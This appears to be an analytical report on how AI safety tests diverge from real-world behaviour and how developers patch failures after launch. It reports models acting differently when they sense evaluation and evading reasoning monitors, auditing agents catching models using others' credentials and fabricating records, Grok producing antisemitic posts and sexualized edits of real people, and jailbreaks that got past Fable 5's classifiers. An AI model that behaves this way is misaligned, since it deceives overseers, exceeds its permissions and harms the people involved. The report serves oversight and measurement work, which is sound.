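People usually worry that a model will behave well in a test and badly after release. Hobbhahn (2025) supports this worry in *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, which summarizes experiments in which removing a model's awareness of the test increased covert harmful behavior and adding awareness reduced it. In that case, a good test score overstates how well the model will behave after release.

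*Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026), an OpenAI study published on November 3, compared six models' behavior in a safety test called "Respecting Warnings" with their behavior in similar situations in real use of Codex. All six did worse in the test than in real use, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points, according to Infobae. The models' reasoning mentioned being tested in 57.0–83.7% of test runs and 4.6–23.5% of real cases.

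Models' success seems to have depended more on what they thought the test was for than on whether they recognized it as a test. They succeeded 61.3% of the time when they correctly guessed that it was about respecting warnings, but 22.8% of the time when they guessed that it was about resisting malicious instructions hidden in their materials, presumably because they took the warning for a trick and ignored it. Hsu and Arnesen then ran an experiment to check the cause. Telling the models only that they were being evaluated made no significant difference, while telling them the right or wrong purpose substantially raised or lowered their success. Infobae notes that the study matched tests to real cases only approximately and covered only six models.

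*Not All Eval-Awareness is Equal* reports a similar pattern in another model, Qwen3-32B, whose weights are public. The model complied with requests 24 to 46 percentage points more often when its reasoning treated them as a test of its ability to follow instructions than when it treated them as a test of its limits. A developer who knows only that a model noticed the test therefore can't tell whether the score is too high or too low.

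Anthropic has reported how often a model's awareness of being tested affects its behavior in tests, but not in which direction. For Claude Mythos 5.2, it used tools that read the model's internal state as well as its words. In 43% of its automated audit transcripts, it found signs that the model treated the situation as a test and that this affected a real choice. The figure was 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. In the LessWrong post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) criticizes Anthropic for giving little or no estimate of how awareness changes the model's behavior. The criticism seems fair, because 43% of the runs may be unlike real use, and readers need to know what the model would have done in them if it had not treated them as tests.

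Counting how often models write about being tested will also miss some cases, because, as *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* points out, a model may adjust its behavior without mentioning that it has noticed a test. According to OpenAI's card for GPT-6.2 Astra, quoted by Mowshowitz in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the model showed more signs of evaluation awareness than GPT-6 Astra and, in some tests, was better at evading monitoring of its reasoning. These two findings are more worrying together than separately. Redwood Research argues that if models often know they are being audited and can hide misalignment when they do, alignment tests shouldn't be expected to catch a misaligned model. It suggests measuring how well a model can evade detection and using that to decide how far to trust its other test results.

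*Evaluation Awareness as a Threat to External Validity in AI Evaluations* lists several ways developers can reduce the problem: making tests resemble real use, limiting what models learn about tests during training, and suppressing models' awareness of being tested. OpenAI also described giving auditing agents a lot of computing power to search for failures. Infobae reports that these agents found models using other people's credentials to complete tasks and fabricating records without telling the user. Even if a model suspected a test, such a finding shows that it will behave this way under some conditions, though not how often.

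### Faults too rare to see

Even a perfectly realistic test can miss a rare fault. The formula used earlier for METR's ten clean runs has a simple approximation when the number of trials is large. If testers run *n* representative, independent trials and see no failures, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate is:

*highest plausible rate ≈ 3 ÷ n*

The 3 comes from the chance of seeing no failures in *n* conversations, which is (1 − *p*)ⁿ for a failure rate of *p*. This chance falls to 5% when *n* × *p* is about 3. A million conversations without a failure therefore rule out, with 95% confidence, a rate above about 3 in a million, but they don't show that the rate is zero.

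Williams and colleagues mention a catastrophic failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations. A simulation of a million conversations has about a 9.5% chance (1 − e^(−0.1)) of containing at least one such failure. Testers would need about 30 million conversations for a 95% chance of seeing one. A product with 100 million conversations a day would produce about ten daily.

The limit is less strict for common faults, but it still matters when a model has hundreds of millions of users. OpenAI audited about 700,000 real GPT-5.4 conversations for new kinds of misalignment and found none. Assuming that the audit would catch anything that appeared at least ten times, OpenAI could rule out new kinds that occurred more than about once in 35,000 answers. If each of ChatGPT's 500 million weekly users in spring 2025 had received one answer a week, a fault just below that threshold would have occurred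 about 14,000 times a week.

Testers can find rare faults more efficiently if they know where to look. Suppose the one-in-10-million fault occurs only in conversations about medication doses, which make up one in 1,000 conversations. Within that topic, the fault occurs once in 10,000 conversations, so testing 30,000 of them gives a 95% chance of finding it. Testers can then multiply the fault rate within the topic by the topic's share of all conversations to estimate the overall rate. Williams and colleagues suggest using a skewed sample and correcting for it in this way. But someone has to suspect the topic first, so testers can still miss faults in topics they didn't think to check. Old conversations also won't help if the fault depends on a new feature that nobody has used yet.

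### The case for learning from release

These limits are a good argument for releasing models early and gradually. Real users make more varied requests than test writers think of, they use the actual product, and there is no test for the model to detect. A developer that starts with a small group of users can find common faults while few people are exposed to them.

Suppose again that a product has 100 million conversations a day, and the developer gives a new model 1% of them. A fault that occurs once in 10,000 conversations will appear about 100 times on the first day, compared with 10,000 times in a full release. That is enough for the developer to notice it and roll the model back. A small release can also reveal rarer faults if it runs for longer. The one-in-10-million fault has a 10% chance of appearing in a one-day trial of this size, and a 95% chance in a 30-day trial.

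The weakness of the argument is that a fault can occur without the developer learning about it. OpenAI tried its sycophantic GPT-4o update on a small group of users, who seemed to like it. A limited release helps only if the developer measures the right things during it. Some harms also take longer to appear than a short trial lasts. A user may become emotionally dependent on a model over several weeks, and may never report it.

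Developers also shouldn't rely on release to find out how often some kinds of harm happen. The first time a model helps someone make a biological weapon, or an agent damages another company's systems, the harm may be irreversible, and it may fall on outsiders who never agreed to take part in a trial. A developer has to test for these harms directly and add safeguards in case the tests miss something.

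Gradual release therefore works best for faults that are fairly common, quick to show up and easy to reverse. A developer can reasonably learn about a wrong tone or an unhelpful refusal from the first 1% of users. Even then, the developer should decide before launch what to measure and what result would make it roll the model back.

### Which surprises count against the testing

Whether a fault found after launch counts against the testing depends first on how common it is. The expected number of cases in testing is the fault's rate in real use multiplied by the number of representative trials the developer ran. If that number is well above three, testers should almost certainly have seen the fault, and its absence from their results needs an explanation other than chance. GPT-5.4's calculator hacking occurred 35.2 times per 100,000 answers in real use, so 200,000 simulated answers should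 contain about 70 cases. OpenAI's simulation forecast 1.7 per 100,000, and bad luck can't explain a gap that large. The error counts against the simulation, though OpenAI was at least tracking the behavior.

If the answer is well below three, a missed fault usually doesn't count against the testing. Grave and foreseeable hazards are an exception. A developer can't excuse a model's help with a nerve agent by saying that almost nobody asks for it, because the developer could have written those requests itself.

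A surprise is weaker evidence if conditions changed after launch. People may start using a model for something new, which no sample of older conversations would include. But if the developer released a new tool at the same time as the model, it knew about the change and could have tested the two together. Small changes in rates are also weak evidence. Williams and colleagues found that the rate of a misbehavior often varied more while a single model was in use than from one model to the next, although changes to system prompts may explain part of this.

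Evaluation awareness is a poor excuse for a developer that already knew about it. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* notes that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all tie deployment and safeguard decisions to risk thresholds that depend partly on test results. If a company reports in its own card that the model often recognizes tests but still relies on a reassuring score, worse behavior after launch counts against that decision. Better behavior after launch, as with OpenAI's six models, also means that the test was inaccurate.

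One miss among 20 forecasts is little cause for concern, since even well-made 95% ranges would miss about one in 20. It is worse for a company to publish no forecast and then describe whatever happens as within expectations, or to be surprised by the same fault in its next model, when it already has real examples of the fault to test with.

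## What traces does a reactive fix leave?

When a released model misbehaves in public, outsiders often see the company change something before it explains anything. The timing of the change, and how closely it is tailored to the case that made the news, can suggest whether the company began working on the fault before or after somebody reported it.

### The layers of a fix

A chatbot has several parts that a company can change separately. Companies rarely publish how long each kind of change takes, so the speeds given here are rough.

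| What the company changes | Speed | Breadth of the effect | What outsiders can see |
|---|---|---|---|
| System prompt | Minutes to hours | Every conversation in that product, though the model may follow the new instruction unevenly | The exact wording, if the company publishes its prompts |
| Filter or classifier | Hours for a list of blocked words, days or weeks for a newly trained classifier | Only the requests or answers that it flags | Refusals in a standard wording, or answers that break off |
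| Feature restriction | Hours | Everyone who uses the feature, including for harmless purposes | A missing button, a usage cap or a paywall |
| Rollback | Hours to a day or so | Everything that the update changed, good or bad | The return of the old behavior, including its faults |
| Retraining | Days to weeks, plus testing | Potentially every answer | Often only a new version name, and sometimes nothing |

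With GPT-4o in April 2025, OpenAI used both a prompt change and a rollback.

Lucas Hansen, cofounder of the nonprofit CivAI, pointed out in Fortune (2025) that a new system prompt can change a model's behavior quickly without a full update. But a prompt's effect is limited. The New York Times asked successive versions of Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's xAI, the same questions. By July 11, 2025, xAI's updates had moved the answers to the right on more than half of the questions, especially on government and the economy, according to The Decoder. Grok still leaned left on abortion and discrimination.

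Retraining a model to fix one fault may also change its answers on unrelated subjects, so the company needs to repeat its other tests. In *Model Equality Testing*, Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024) trained one of Meta's Llama models further on computer code. When the original and retrained models continued passages from Wikipedia, a statistical test could tell the two models apart more often than not.

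Microsoft's Bing chat is an early example of a feature restriction. Microsoft opened the chatbot to a limited group of users on February 7, 2023, and within days people were publishing long conversations in which it insulted them or declared its love. On February 17, Microsoft limited users to five exchanges per conversation and 50 per day, explaining that very long sessions could confuse the model. Four days later it raised the limits to six and 60. The limits kept users out of the long conversations where the odd behavior occurred, so Microsoft could impose them without fixing the behavior itself. They also blocked people who had a good use for long conversations.

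The speed of a fix is informative only when compared with how long the fix takes to build. Anyone can write a new line for a system prompt in ten minutes, so a same-day prompt change is weak evidence either way. If a company deploys a classifier trained on thousands of examples the day after the first report, it must have started building the classifier before that report.

### Signs that work began after the report

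One sign is that the remedy names the viral example. A company that had already studied a type of fault would be more likely to write a remedy for the whole type. If a chatbot insults a politician and the company adds an instruction not to insult that politician, the company has probably just learned of the problem from the news. However, it may have chosen a narrow instruction because thousands of people were copying the viral example that day, and this was the quickest way to stop them while staff worked on a broader remedy.

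Another sign is that similar cases still fail. If the chatbot no longer insults that politician but still insults her colleagues, or insults her in French, the company probably fixed only the reported case. This is usually the most informative of the signs discussed here, because a team that had prepared for the hazard would have had variations to test against. But no fix stops everything, and people publish the attempts that succeed. If a fix stops 99% of attempts and 1,000 people try once each, about ten will succeed, and their screenshots may make the fix look useless. An outsider also needs to know how many attempts failed.

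A company may also cut off access before it gives a cause, which suggests that it didn't recognize the fault. This is weak evidence on its own, because a well-prepared company would also shut off a malfunctioning feature before investigating.

Finally, tests for the hazard may first appear in the documents for the next release. For example, OpenAI's system card for GPT-5 included a sycophancy test after the company had admitted launching the GPT-4o update without one. Without such an admission, a test's first appearance is weaker evidence of a reactive fix, because the company may have run the test for years and published the results only when people began to ask about the subject. Scores for older models in the new document don't show that the test existed when those models launched, since a company can run a new test on an old model.

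A team in a hurry tends to cut access, write a narrow remedy and miss nearby cases together, so finding all three is not much stronger evidence of a reactive fix than finding one or two.

### Grok's antisemitic posts

In July 2025 Grok's account on X, Musk's social network, praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". Outsiders could follow part of the repair because xAI had already begun publishing Grok's system prompts on GitHub, a site for sharing code. *xAI posts Grok's behind-the-scenes prompts* reports that the company did this in response to an incident in May, when Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in unrelated conversations. xAI blamed that on an unauthorized change. Few other major AI companies published their system prompts.

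On July 4, Musk announced that xAI had improved Grok significantly. Over the holiday weekend, xAI added instructions to the published prompt, according to PolitiFact. They told Grok to assume that viewpoints from the media were biased and not to shy away from politically incorrect claims. (Accounts differ slightly on the date. The Decoder has the second instruction in place by Sunday, July 6, while Fortune dates the prompt change to Monday.)

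xAI's own timeline starts later. It said that at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on July 7 it updated some code that feeds the bot, and that this accidentally brought back a set of old instructions, according to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*. Staff noticed bad responses the next morning. The update was live for 16 hours, until about 3 p.m., when xAI temporarily disabled the bot. Late that day, the company deleted the line about politically incorrect claims from the published prompt, as *Grok praises Hitler, gives credit to Musk for removing "woke filters"* reports.

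In its later apology, xAI blamed the old instructions for making the bot mirror the tone and context of posts on X, even extremist ones. It called the episode an isolated incident and said the underlying model was not at fault, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI company xAI apologizes "deeply" for Grok's "horrific behavior"*. xAI said it had removed the old code, restructured the system and begun publishing the bot's new prompt.

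The public record confirms when xAI added and deleted the line about political correctness, but not the explanation, because readers of the published prompt could not see the code that brought in the old instructions. Aaron Reichlin-Melnick, a senior fellow at the American Immigration Council, suspected that the deleted line was to blame. Someone at xAI may have suspected the same, or may have removed the line as a precaution before anyone had found the cause.

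xAI released Grok 4 on July 9. Its prompt still allowed politically incorrect statements if they were well supported, although xAI had removed that permission from Grok 3, as The Decoder noted. This could mean that xAI had concluded the line was harmless, or that it had fixed Grok 3, the product in the news, and nobody had checked Grok 4.

Calling Grok's July failure an "isolated incident" is generous, given the earlier episodes PolitiFact lists. Grok had posted "white genocide" replies and Holocaust denial two months before, and in February someone had manipulated it to not name Musk when asked who spread misinformation. By July, xAI had good reason to expect that a small change to Grok's instructions could have ugly public results. It could have run the changed bot on a sample of real posts, including extremist ones, before deploying it. If xAI is right that the bot copied the tone of such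 posts, even a small test would probably have caught the fault.

Grok 4 soon needed a fix too. xAI said that when users asked the model for its surname, it searched the internet and found the "MechaHitler" meme, which the first incident had produced. When users asked "What do you think?", the model searched for the opinions of Musk or xAI and aligned its answer with them. xAI changed the prompt, and the programmer Simon Willison thought the most relevant addition was a line requiring the model's responses to come from independent analysis (Willison quotes both the announcement and the new line).

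xAI's announcement named the two embarrassing questions, but the line that Willison picked out is broader than either of them. An outsider could test whether it works broadly by asking Grok for its middle name, or for its view on a dispute in which Musk has taken a side. With Grok 4's model card still unpublished, outsiders couldn't check whether xAI had tested for these faults before launch.

### Grok's edits of real people's photographs

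In late December 2025, X users began asking Grok to undress people in photographs, and Grok posted the results publicly. According to Computer Weekly's *Ofcom begins investigation of explicit image generation on Grok*, the research group AI Forensics studied images from 50,000 posts mentioning Grok between December 25 and January 1 and found that 53% of the images showed people in minimal clothing. Of those images, 81% showed people presenting as women, and Google's Gemini model judged that 2% showed people who looked 18 or younger.

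X and xAI responded in stages:

- At the start of January, X's safety account warned that people who used Grok to make illegal content would face consequences, as Indonesia Tribune's *Ofcom Investigates Elon Musk's X Over Grok AI Sexual Deepfakes* (2026) reports.
- Grok's media tab disappeared, according to Gamereactor's *Ofcom escalates Grok probe*.
- In the week before the main restriction, the company limited image generation and editing, according to Bloomberg's *XAI Blocks Grok From Making Sexualized Images of Real People* (2026).
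- On January 14, X announced that the Grok account could no longer edit real people into revealing clothing such as bikinis, for paying users or anyone else. DW reported that X had also begun blocking the generation of such images by location. *Undressed Images Spur Regulators* explains that this second block applied where the images are illegal.

Removing the media tab would have made the images harder to browse without preventing anyone from making new ones. Almost three weeks passed between the first posts in the AI Forensics sample and the block on January 14. The previous July, xAI had disabled the whole Grok bot within 16 hours of a bad update, so it could have acted faster. The delay suggests the company was slow to accept that the feature itself was at fault, though shutting down image editing would also have taken it away from lawful users.

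The order of events also suggests that outside pressure mattered. Ofcom, the British communications regulator, contacted X on January 5 and gave it until January 9 to explain how it was protecting users. Ofcom (2026) opened a formal investigation on January 12, two days before X announced the block. X may already have been working on a block when Ofcom contacted it, but neither company has published a record showing this.

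X described the block only as "technological measures", so an outsider can't tell whether the company changed a prompt, added a classifier or switched off part of the editing tool. Some similar requests still got past the block. TechSpot mentioned reports that the restriction was easy to get around. According to The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026), Reuters found that Grok still produced sexualized images even after being told that the people in them had not consented. Neither report shows how often such attempts succeeded.

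This hazard was foreseeable, since Ofcom had already fined an AI "nudification" site, which makes fake nude images of people, over its age checks. Any earlier work on the problem should appear in the annual risk reports that the EU's Digital Services Act requires from X. X had produced three, and none mentioned or assessed Grok, according to Vergnolle (2026) in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*. One of the reports rated the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item".

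Vergnolle argues that X should have included Grok because Grok is either part of X or a related system. X may have read the law differently, or xAI may have tested the feature without telling anyone. She also cites a press report that Grok's safety team had only two or three people for most of 2025. If that is right, extensive unpublished testing is less likely.

### What the regulators have found so far

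Ofcom had issued neither a final decision on Grok nor the provisional notice that comes before one when it last updated its case page on October 14, 2026. Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) did identify one concern, which was not directly connected with the reports about Grok. In certain circumstances, accounts without age verification could view pornography that X was supposed to restrict. X fixed this, and Ofcom then narrowed the investigation to the duties concerning illegal content, without making a finding on child protection.

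The European Commission opened its own case on January 26 to examine whether X had properly assessed and reduced the risks of deploying Grok's functions (*Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act*, 2026). Vergnolle still treated the case as undecided on December 3. The UK Information Commissioner's Office also started an investigation, according to the law firm CMS's *Grok in deep trouble over deepfakes*.

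Ofcom's investigation could settle whether X assessed the risks of image editing before launching it. British law requires a platform to update its risk assessment before making any significant change to its service. If X did so, there should be a dated document, and Ofcom has the power to demand it.

Some of the later fixes apply only in Britain. Ofcom could not investigate the creation of illegal images in the standalone Grok service, because the law does not fully cover chatbots, but it persuaded xAI, now called SpaceXAI, to restrict the service. According to Ofcom, the company first blocked images of real people in revealing clothing. It later stopped users with UK internet addresses from making or viewing pornographic images on the service, and stopped companion characters such as "Ani" from having sexually explicit conversations with UK users. When a company makes a fix only where a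 regulator asked for it, the regulator is the most likely reason for the change. However, a company may also limit such restrictions to one country because the material is legal for adults in many others.

### How outsiders detect an unannounced change

Outsiders knew how xAI had changed Grok's prompt because the company published the prompt. With most products, they have to detect changes from the model's answers.

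The simplest method is to ask the same questions repeatedly and save the dated answers, much as the Times did with Grok. A single pair of screenshots is poor evidence of a patch, because models generate text partly at random and their answers vary even when nothing has changed. If a model refuses a certain request 30% of the time, someone who asks once in March and once in April has a 42% chance (2 × 0.3 × 0.7) of getting one refusal and one answer, even though the model hasn't changed.

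Gao and colleagues developed a more reliable method, which they call model equality testing. It compares two sets of answers and estimates whether the same model, run in the same way, could have produced both. In their main experiments, the procedure worked as follows:

1. Choose a set of prompts. They used 25 short passages from Wikipedia in five languages, and asked the model to continue each one for up to 50 tokens.
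2. Collect two sets of answers, with an average of ten answers per prompt in each. One set comes from a trusted reference and the other from the service under test. To find out whether a service has changed over time, the reference can be an earlier set of answers from the same service.
3. Compare answers to the same prompt in pairs, and count the positions at which both have the same token.
4. Combine the average counts into a single distance.
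5. Work out how large a distance chance alone would produce. One way is to shuffle the answers between the two sets many times and recalculate the distance each time. If the real distance is larger than 95% of the shuffled ones, conclude that the two sets differ.

The distance in the fourth step is:

*distance = average match within the old set + average match within the new set − 2 × average match between the sets*

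Suppose two old answers match at 12 positions on average, two new answers match at 14, and an old and a new answer match at 9. The distance is 12 + 14 − (2 × 9) = 8. If nothing had changed, all three averages would be about the same and the distance would be close to zero.

Gao and colleagues first tried the test on changes they had made themselves. Some changes added watermarks, hidden statistical patterns that mark a text as machine-written. Others used quantization, which stores the model's numbers less precisely to save money. The test detected these changes in a median of 77.4% of trials, though it detected the mildest quantization much less often. It was better at detecting that one model had replaced another, with a rate of 100% for every pair outside the Llama family and about 75% for some pairs within it.

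They then tested 31 commercial services that offered Meta's Llama models in summer 2024. Eleven gave answers that differed detectably from those of Meta's published weights. Each audit cost less than a dollar, so an individual user could afford one.

Later researchers have used the test to look for fraud. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) applied it to three "shadow APIs", unofficial services that claim to provide well-known models. On tests of mathematics and science, one service's supposed GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5 gave answers that differed statistically from those of the official models. The researchers combined the test with a method that tries to identify a model from its answers. They warned that passing the equality test, which covers only the prompts in the sample, does not certify that a service is honest.

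Anyone looking for a safety patch needs to test prompts close to the suspected fault. Retraining may show up even in answers to unrelated prompts, as it did when Gao and colleagues trained a model on code, but a filter that blocks only requests to undress people would leave answers about Wikipedia unchanged. The tester also has to use the right product, since a new system prompt in a chat app may not affect the API.

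Someone also has to collect the first set of answers before the incident, because the old version may be gone afterward. Regular monitoring solves this but creates false alarms. If a tester collects two fresh sets of answers every day and accepts a 5% risk of a false alarm each time, the chance of at least one false alarm in 30 days is about 79% (1 − 0.95³⁰), even if the model never changes. Requiring stronger evidence each day reduces false alarms, but the tester needs more answers to detect a real change.

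Even a clear test result can't show why a company changed its model. A safety patch, a cheaper way of running the model and a programming error can all change its answers. Gao and colleagues tested services from nine companies, only two of which had disclosed optimizations that could alter the answers. A change is more likely to be a response to an incident if it comes the next day and affects only prompts on that subject. But the test can only date the release of the fix. The company may have started work on it months earlier and brought the release forward when the first complaints came in.

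## What does it mean when a tested safeguard is bypassed within days?

Testing and patching are hard to tell apart in the case of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, because the company did a lot of both. It released the model on June 9, 2026, after months of work on its safeguards. Three days later, a reported bypass led the US government to restrict access. The model returned on July 1 with a new classifier.

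### What Anthropic tested before the launch

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same model with different safeguards. Without safeguards, the model wrote a full working exploit for flaws in Firefox in 88.4% of trials, compared with 8.8% for the older Opus 4.8. Anthropic gave Mythos 5 only to a small group of trusted partners. It released Fable 5 to the public with added classifiers that hand suspicious requests over to Opus 4.8.

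Anthropic explained in the system card that the check for hacking has two stages. A probe monitors the model's internal activity in every conversation and passes anything suspicious to a separate AI model, which helps decide whether to block it. Anthropic set the classifiers to block many requests that are probably harmless so that fewer harmful ones get through. It calls this a safety margin and made it wider for Fable 5 than for any earlier launch. In the month before the release, Anthropic doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on these safeguards.

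Several groups then tried to break them. The card gives these results:

| Tester | What they attacked | Effort | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public bug bounty | Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards | About 100,000 attempts, or roughly 1,000 hours | No universal jailbreak, two that worked on single tasks |
| Private bug bounty | Fable 5 | 2,000 submissions | No successful jailbreak |
| Anthropic's automated attacker | Fable 5 | Up to 400 turns per run | 5% of tasks completed, against 57% for Opus 4.8 with its usual safeguards |
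| Trajectory Labs, a testing firm | Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards | Five days adapting an earlier attack, about five more seeking a universal one | One Firefox exploit and several simpler tasks, no universal jailbreak |
| UK AI Security Institute | Fable 5's final safeguards | A few hours, then about two more days | Answers to single hacking questions within hours, later some multi-step tasks |

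The 1,000-hour figure became the best known. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Claude Fable 5 is out for public use* reported Anthropic's statement that more than 1,000 hours of testing had produced no universal jailbreak, and CyberScoop described those hours as testing of Fable 5. But the 1,000 hours in the card are Anthropic's estimate for the public bounty, whose participants attacked Opus 4.8. The classifier was the same, but Anthropic had trained a separate probe for each model. The average attempt took about 36 seconds (1,000 hours ÷ 100,000 attempts), so many must have been quick. Anthropic itself disclosed that participants also couldn't automate their attacks through the API or go back a step after a block.

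The UK institute's result is more informative because its testers had the final safeguards, but it is also less reassuring. The institute could not yet get the model to complete long hacking tasks reliably, but it was still improving its attack when Anthropic launched the model. It warned that these were interim results from a compressed testing period and that the time it took did not measure how Fable 5 compared with other models. The same caution applies to a comparison in *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), by the Washington think tank CNAS, which notes that the institute had found a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 within six hours.

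Anthropic wrote in the card that it expected the classifiers to withstand "several days of continuous attack by top red team experts", and promised to update them quickly if a universal jailbreak became public. This forecast has a time frame, though a vague one. The UK institute had disproved it before the launch if any harmful answer counts as a failure, but it had not yet been disproved if only a universal jailbreak counts.

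### From release to suspension

Soon after the release, a hacker known as Pliny the Liberator posted screenshots and claimed to have jailbroken Fable 5. Anthropic disputed this in SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*. It said that some of the answers hadn't come from Fable 5 and that the rest contained only general, publicly available information. It also argued that getting past the model's own refusals does not switch off the separate classifiers. The distinction is reasonable, but Anthropic was judging a claim against its own product.

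The report from Amazon had much greater consequences. Its researchers had got Fable 5 to identify a number of software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code demonstrating how to exploit one. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) gives the sequence, mostly from unnamed sources:

- On the evening of Thursday, June 11, Amazon called administration officials about the report. At least five other companies also contacted officials that evening or the next morning.
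- Early on Friday, officials spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model.
- At 1 p.m., the government gave Anthropic 90 minutes to take down both models, citing a national security threat but no details, according to a source at the company.
- At about 5:30 p.m., the White House sent a letter imposing export controls.
- By about 10 p.m., users had lost access to Fable 5.

The order barred foreign nationals from using the models, even inside the United States. Anthropic said it had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. On June 26 the government let some US organizations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

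### How serious was the bypass?

The public could not read Amazon's report in June, so the argument over how serious it was depended on people who had seen it, most of whom had a stake in the answer.

The administration emphasized the underlying model's capabilities. One official told Axios that other companies' models were not national security threats because they did not surpass the bar Mythos had set. On this view, any hole in the safeguards is alarming because of what a Mythos-class model can do. A source familiar with the government's thinking accused Anthropic of a "lack of seriousness" and said the order would never have happened if the company had fixed the problem or paused access. According to CNAS, the administration publicly described a jailbreak reported by a "highly credible trusted partner", but the partner's credibility doesn't establish how much harm the jailbreak could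 do.

Amazon said little beyond a spokesperson's statement to Axios that governments often seek its advice on security risks and that it keeps those discussions private. The statement suggests that the government approached Amazon, but Amazon reportedly made the call. Kahn (2026) reported in Fortune that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, also spoke with the White House, but found it unclear why Amazon had tested the safeguards or when it first told Anthropic. Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic and had money to lose from the alarm, which is some reason to think its concern was genuine.

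Anthropic called the bypass minor, and its main evidence was a comparison with weaker models. It reported that Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, a Chinese model, could all identify the same vulnerabilities, and that all eight models it tested, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same exploit demonstration.

Katie Moussouris, a security expert who had worked at Microsoft and advised the US government, read the report at Anthropic's request. In Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, she argued that the model had done ordinary defensive work and that the order was misguided. By June 15, about 100 security professionals had signed an open letter against the controls, arguing that other models could already find and exploit software flaws. Moussouris acknowledged that the other signatories had not read the report, so their letter is weak evidence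 about what Amazon found, though it is good evidence about what other models can do. CyberScoop reported that Senator Mark Warner questioned the administration's motives, citing its open hostility toward Anthropic.

Anthropic's comparison is the most specific evidence anyone offered, and a rival with the report could repeat it. But it covers only the vulnerabilities in the report. According to Luta Security, the researchers used code with flaws that were publicly known or that they had planted themselves. Such a test can show that the safeguards let some vulnerability-finding through, but not whether the same method would also uncover flaws that only a Mythos-class model can find, which is what the government had most reason to fear. Anthropic says the method exposed no such capability, but outsiders have only the company's statement to go on.

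The accounts also differ on how much Anthropic knew before the order. CNAS quotes the company as saying the claim rested on "verbal evidence". Moussouris's account suggests Anthropic had given her the written report before the order. Both can be true if the report came from Amazon and officials only described their concerns by phone. In that case, Anthropic had seen the findings and decided they did not justify taking the model down.

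### The new classifier

Working with the government, Anthropic trained a new classifier to block the reported behavior. It said the classifier stopped the specific technique in over 99% of cases, and that in the rest the model might give information too vague to help an attacker.

A 99% blocking rate is less protective than it sounds against someone who can keep trying. If 1% of attempts succeed and attempts are independent, someone who makes 100 has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰). Anthropic may notice a user who triggers a block 99 times, because it also looks for patterns of misuse after the fact. It published no blocking rate for held-out variants of the technique, so the 99% shows that the patch works on the reported case but not whether it works on similar ones.

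Anthropic acknowledged that the new classifier flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging, but gave no figure for the increase. Help Net Security reported that before the suspension, the safeguards activated in fewer than 5% of sessions on average.

Moussouris had predicted that the behavior "cannot meaningfully be fixed" and that any attempt would make the model worse for defense. She was right that the model would get worse for defense, but whether she was right about the fix depends on what counts as meaningful, since blocking one technique is much easier than removing an ability that programmers use every day.

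Anthropic also reported that CAISI, the US government's AI testing center, had tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. CAISI is part of the Commerce Department, which had issued the order, so it had little reason to flatter Anthropic. But this is Anthropic's summary of CAISI's view, and praise for the old safeguards is hard to reconcile with an emergency order issued because of them.

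### Scoring a jailbreak

The government and Anthropic had no agreed way to decide how bad a jailbreak was. In July, Anthropic published a draft Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale it had been developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. It has five levels, from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below.

Assessors score a jailbreak on four criteria and add up the scores to get a provisional level. They can raise that level if the formula seems to understate the danger, but they can't lower it. Anthropic's post gives no score for the Amazon bypass, but the public evidence points roughly as follows:

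| Criterion | What raises the score | Evidence on the Amazon bypass |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | It takes attackers well beyond their existing tools | None, if Anthropic's comparison with weaker models is right |
| Breadth | It works on many targets and kinds of task | Above zero, because it worked on several vulnerabilities, though Anthropic called it narrow |
| Ease of weaponization | Turning it into an attack takes little effort or skill | Mixed: Anthropic called it relatively simple, but Luta Security described several manual steps |
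| Discoverability | Attackers can easily obtain or rediscover it | Low while the report was private, much higher after press coverage |

Capability gain matters most, because a jailbreak that scores zero on it is rated CJS-0 however broad, easy and well known it is. If Anthropic's comparison is right and complete, the government shut down a widely used model over a bypass at the bottom of the scale. If the technique could also uncover flaws that other models miss, it would score above zero on capability gain, and the other three criteria would count too.

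Capability gain also depends on the date. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that revealed the flaw before then would have been severe, but one that reveals it now scores zero because, as IT Brief notes, scanners and existing models can already find it. A bypass's rating can therefore fall as rival models improve, even if the developer never repairs it. That makes sense for measuring added risk, but the rating is little help in judging how well the safeguard worked.

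The verdict of "minor" is harder to accept given Anthropic's own list of what Fable 5 should block. The company wants to allow much of the vulnerability-finding that other models can do, although the safety margin blocks a large share of it. Exploit development, however, is among the high-risk activities it wants to block, and Amazon's researchers got one exploit demonstration. Anthropic can fairly reply that much weaker models could have produced the demonstration, but it still seems to belong to a category that the classifiers were supposed to stop.

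A company that drafts a scale after an incident, and would score zero on it, has a conflict of interest. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) support the scale but object to developers grading jailbreaks of their own models, because developers have a reason to understate the severity. They propose that an independent body do the grading. Gleave runs FAR.AI, a nonprofit that tests models for developers. He reports that companies dispute severity and set their own timetables for fixes, even with FAR.AI's contacts.

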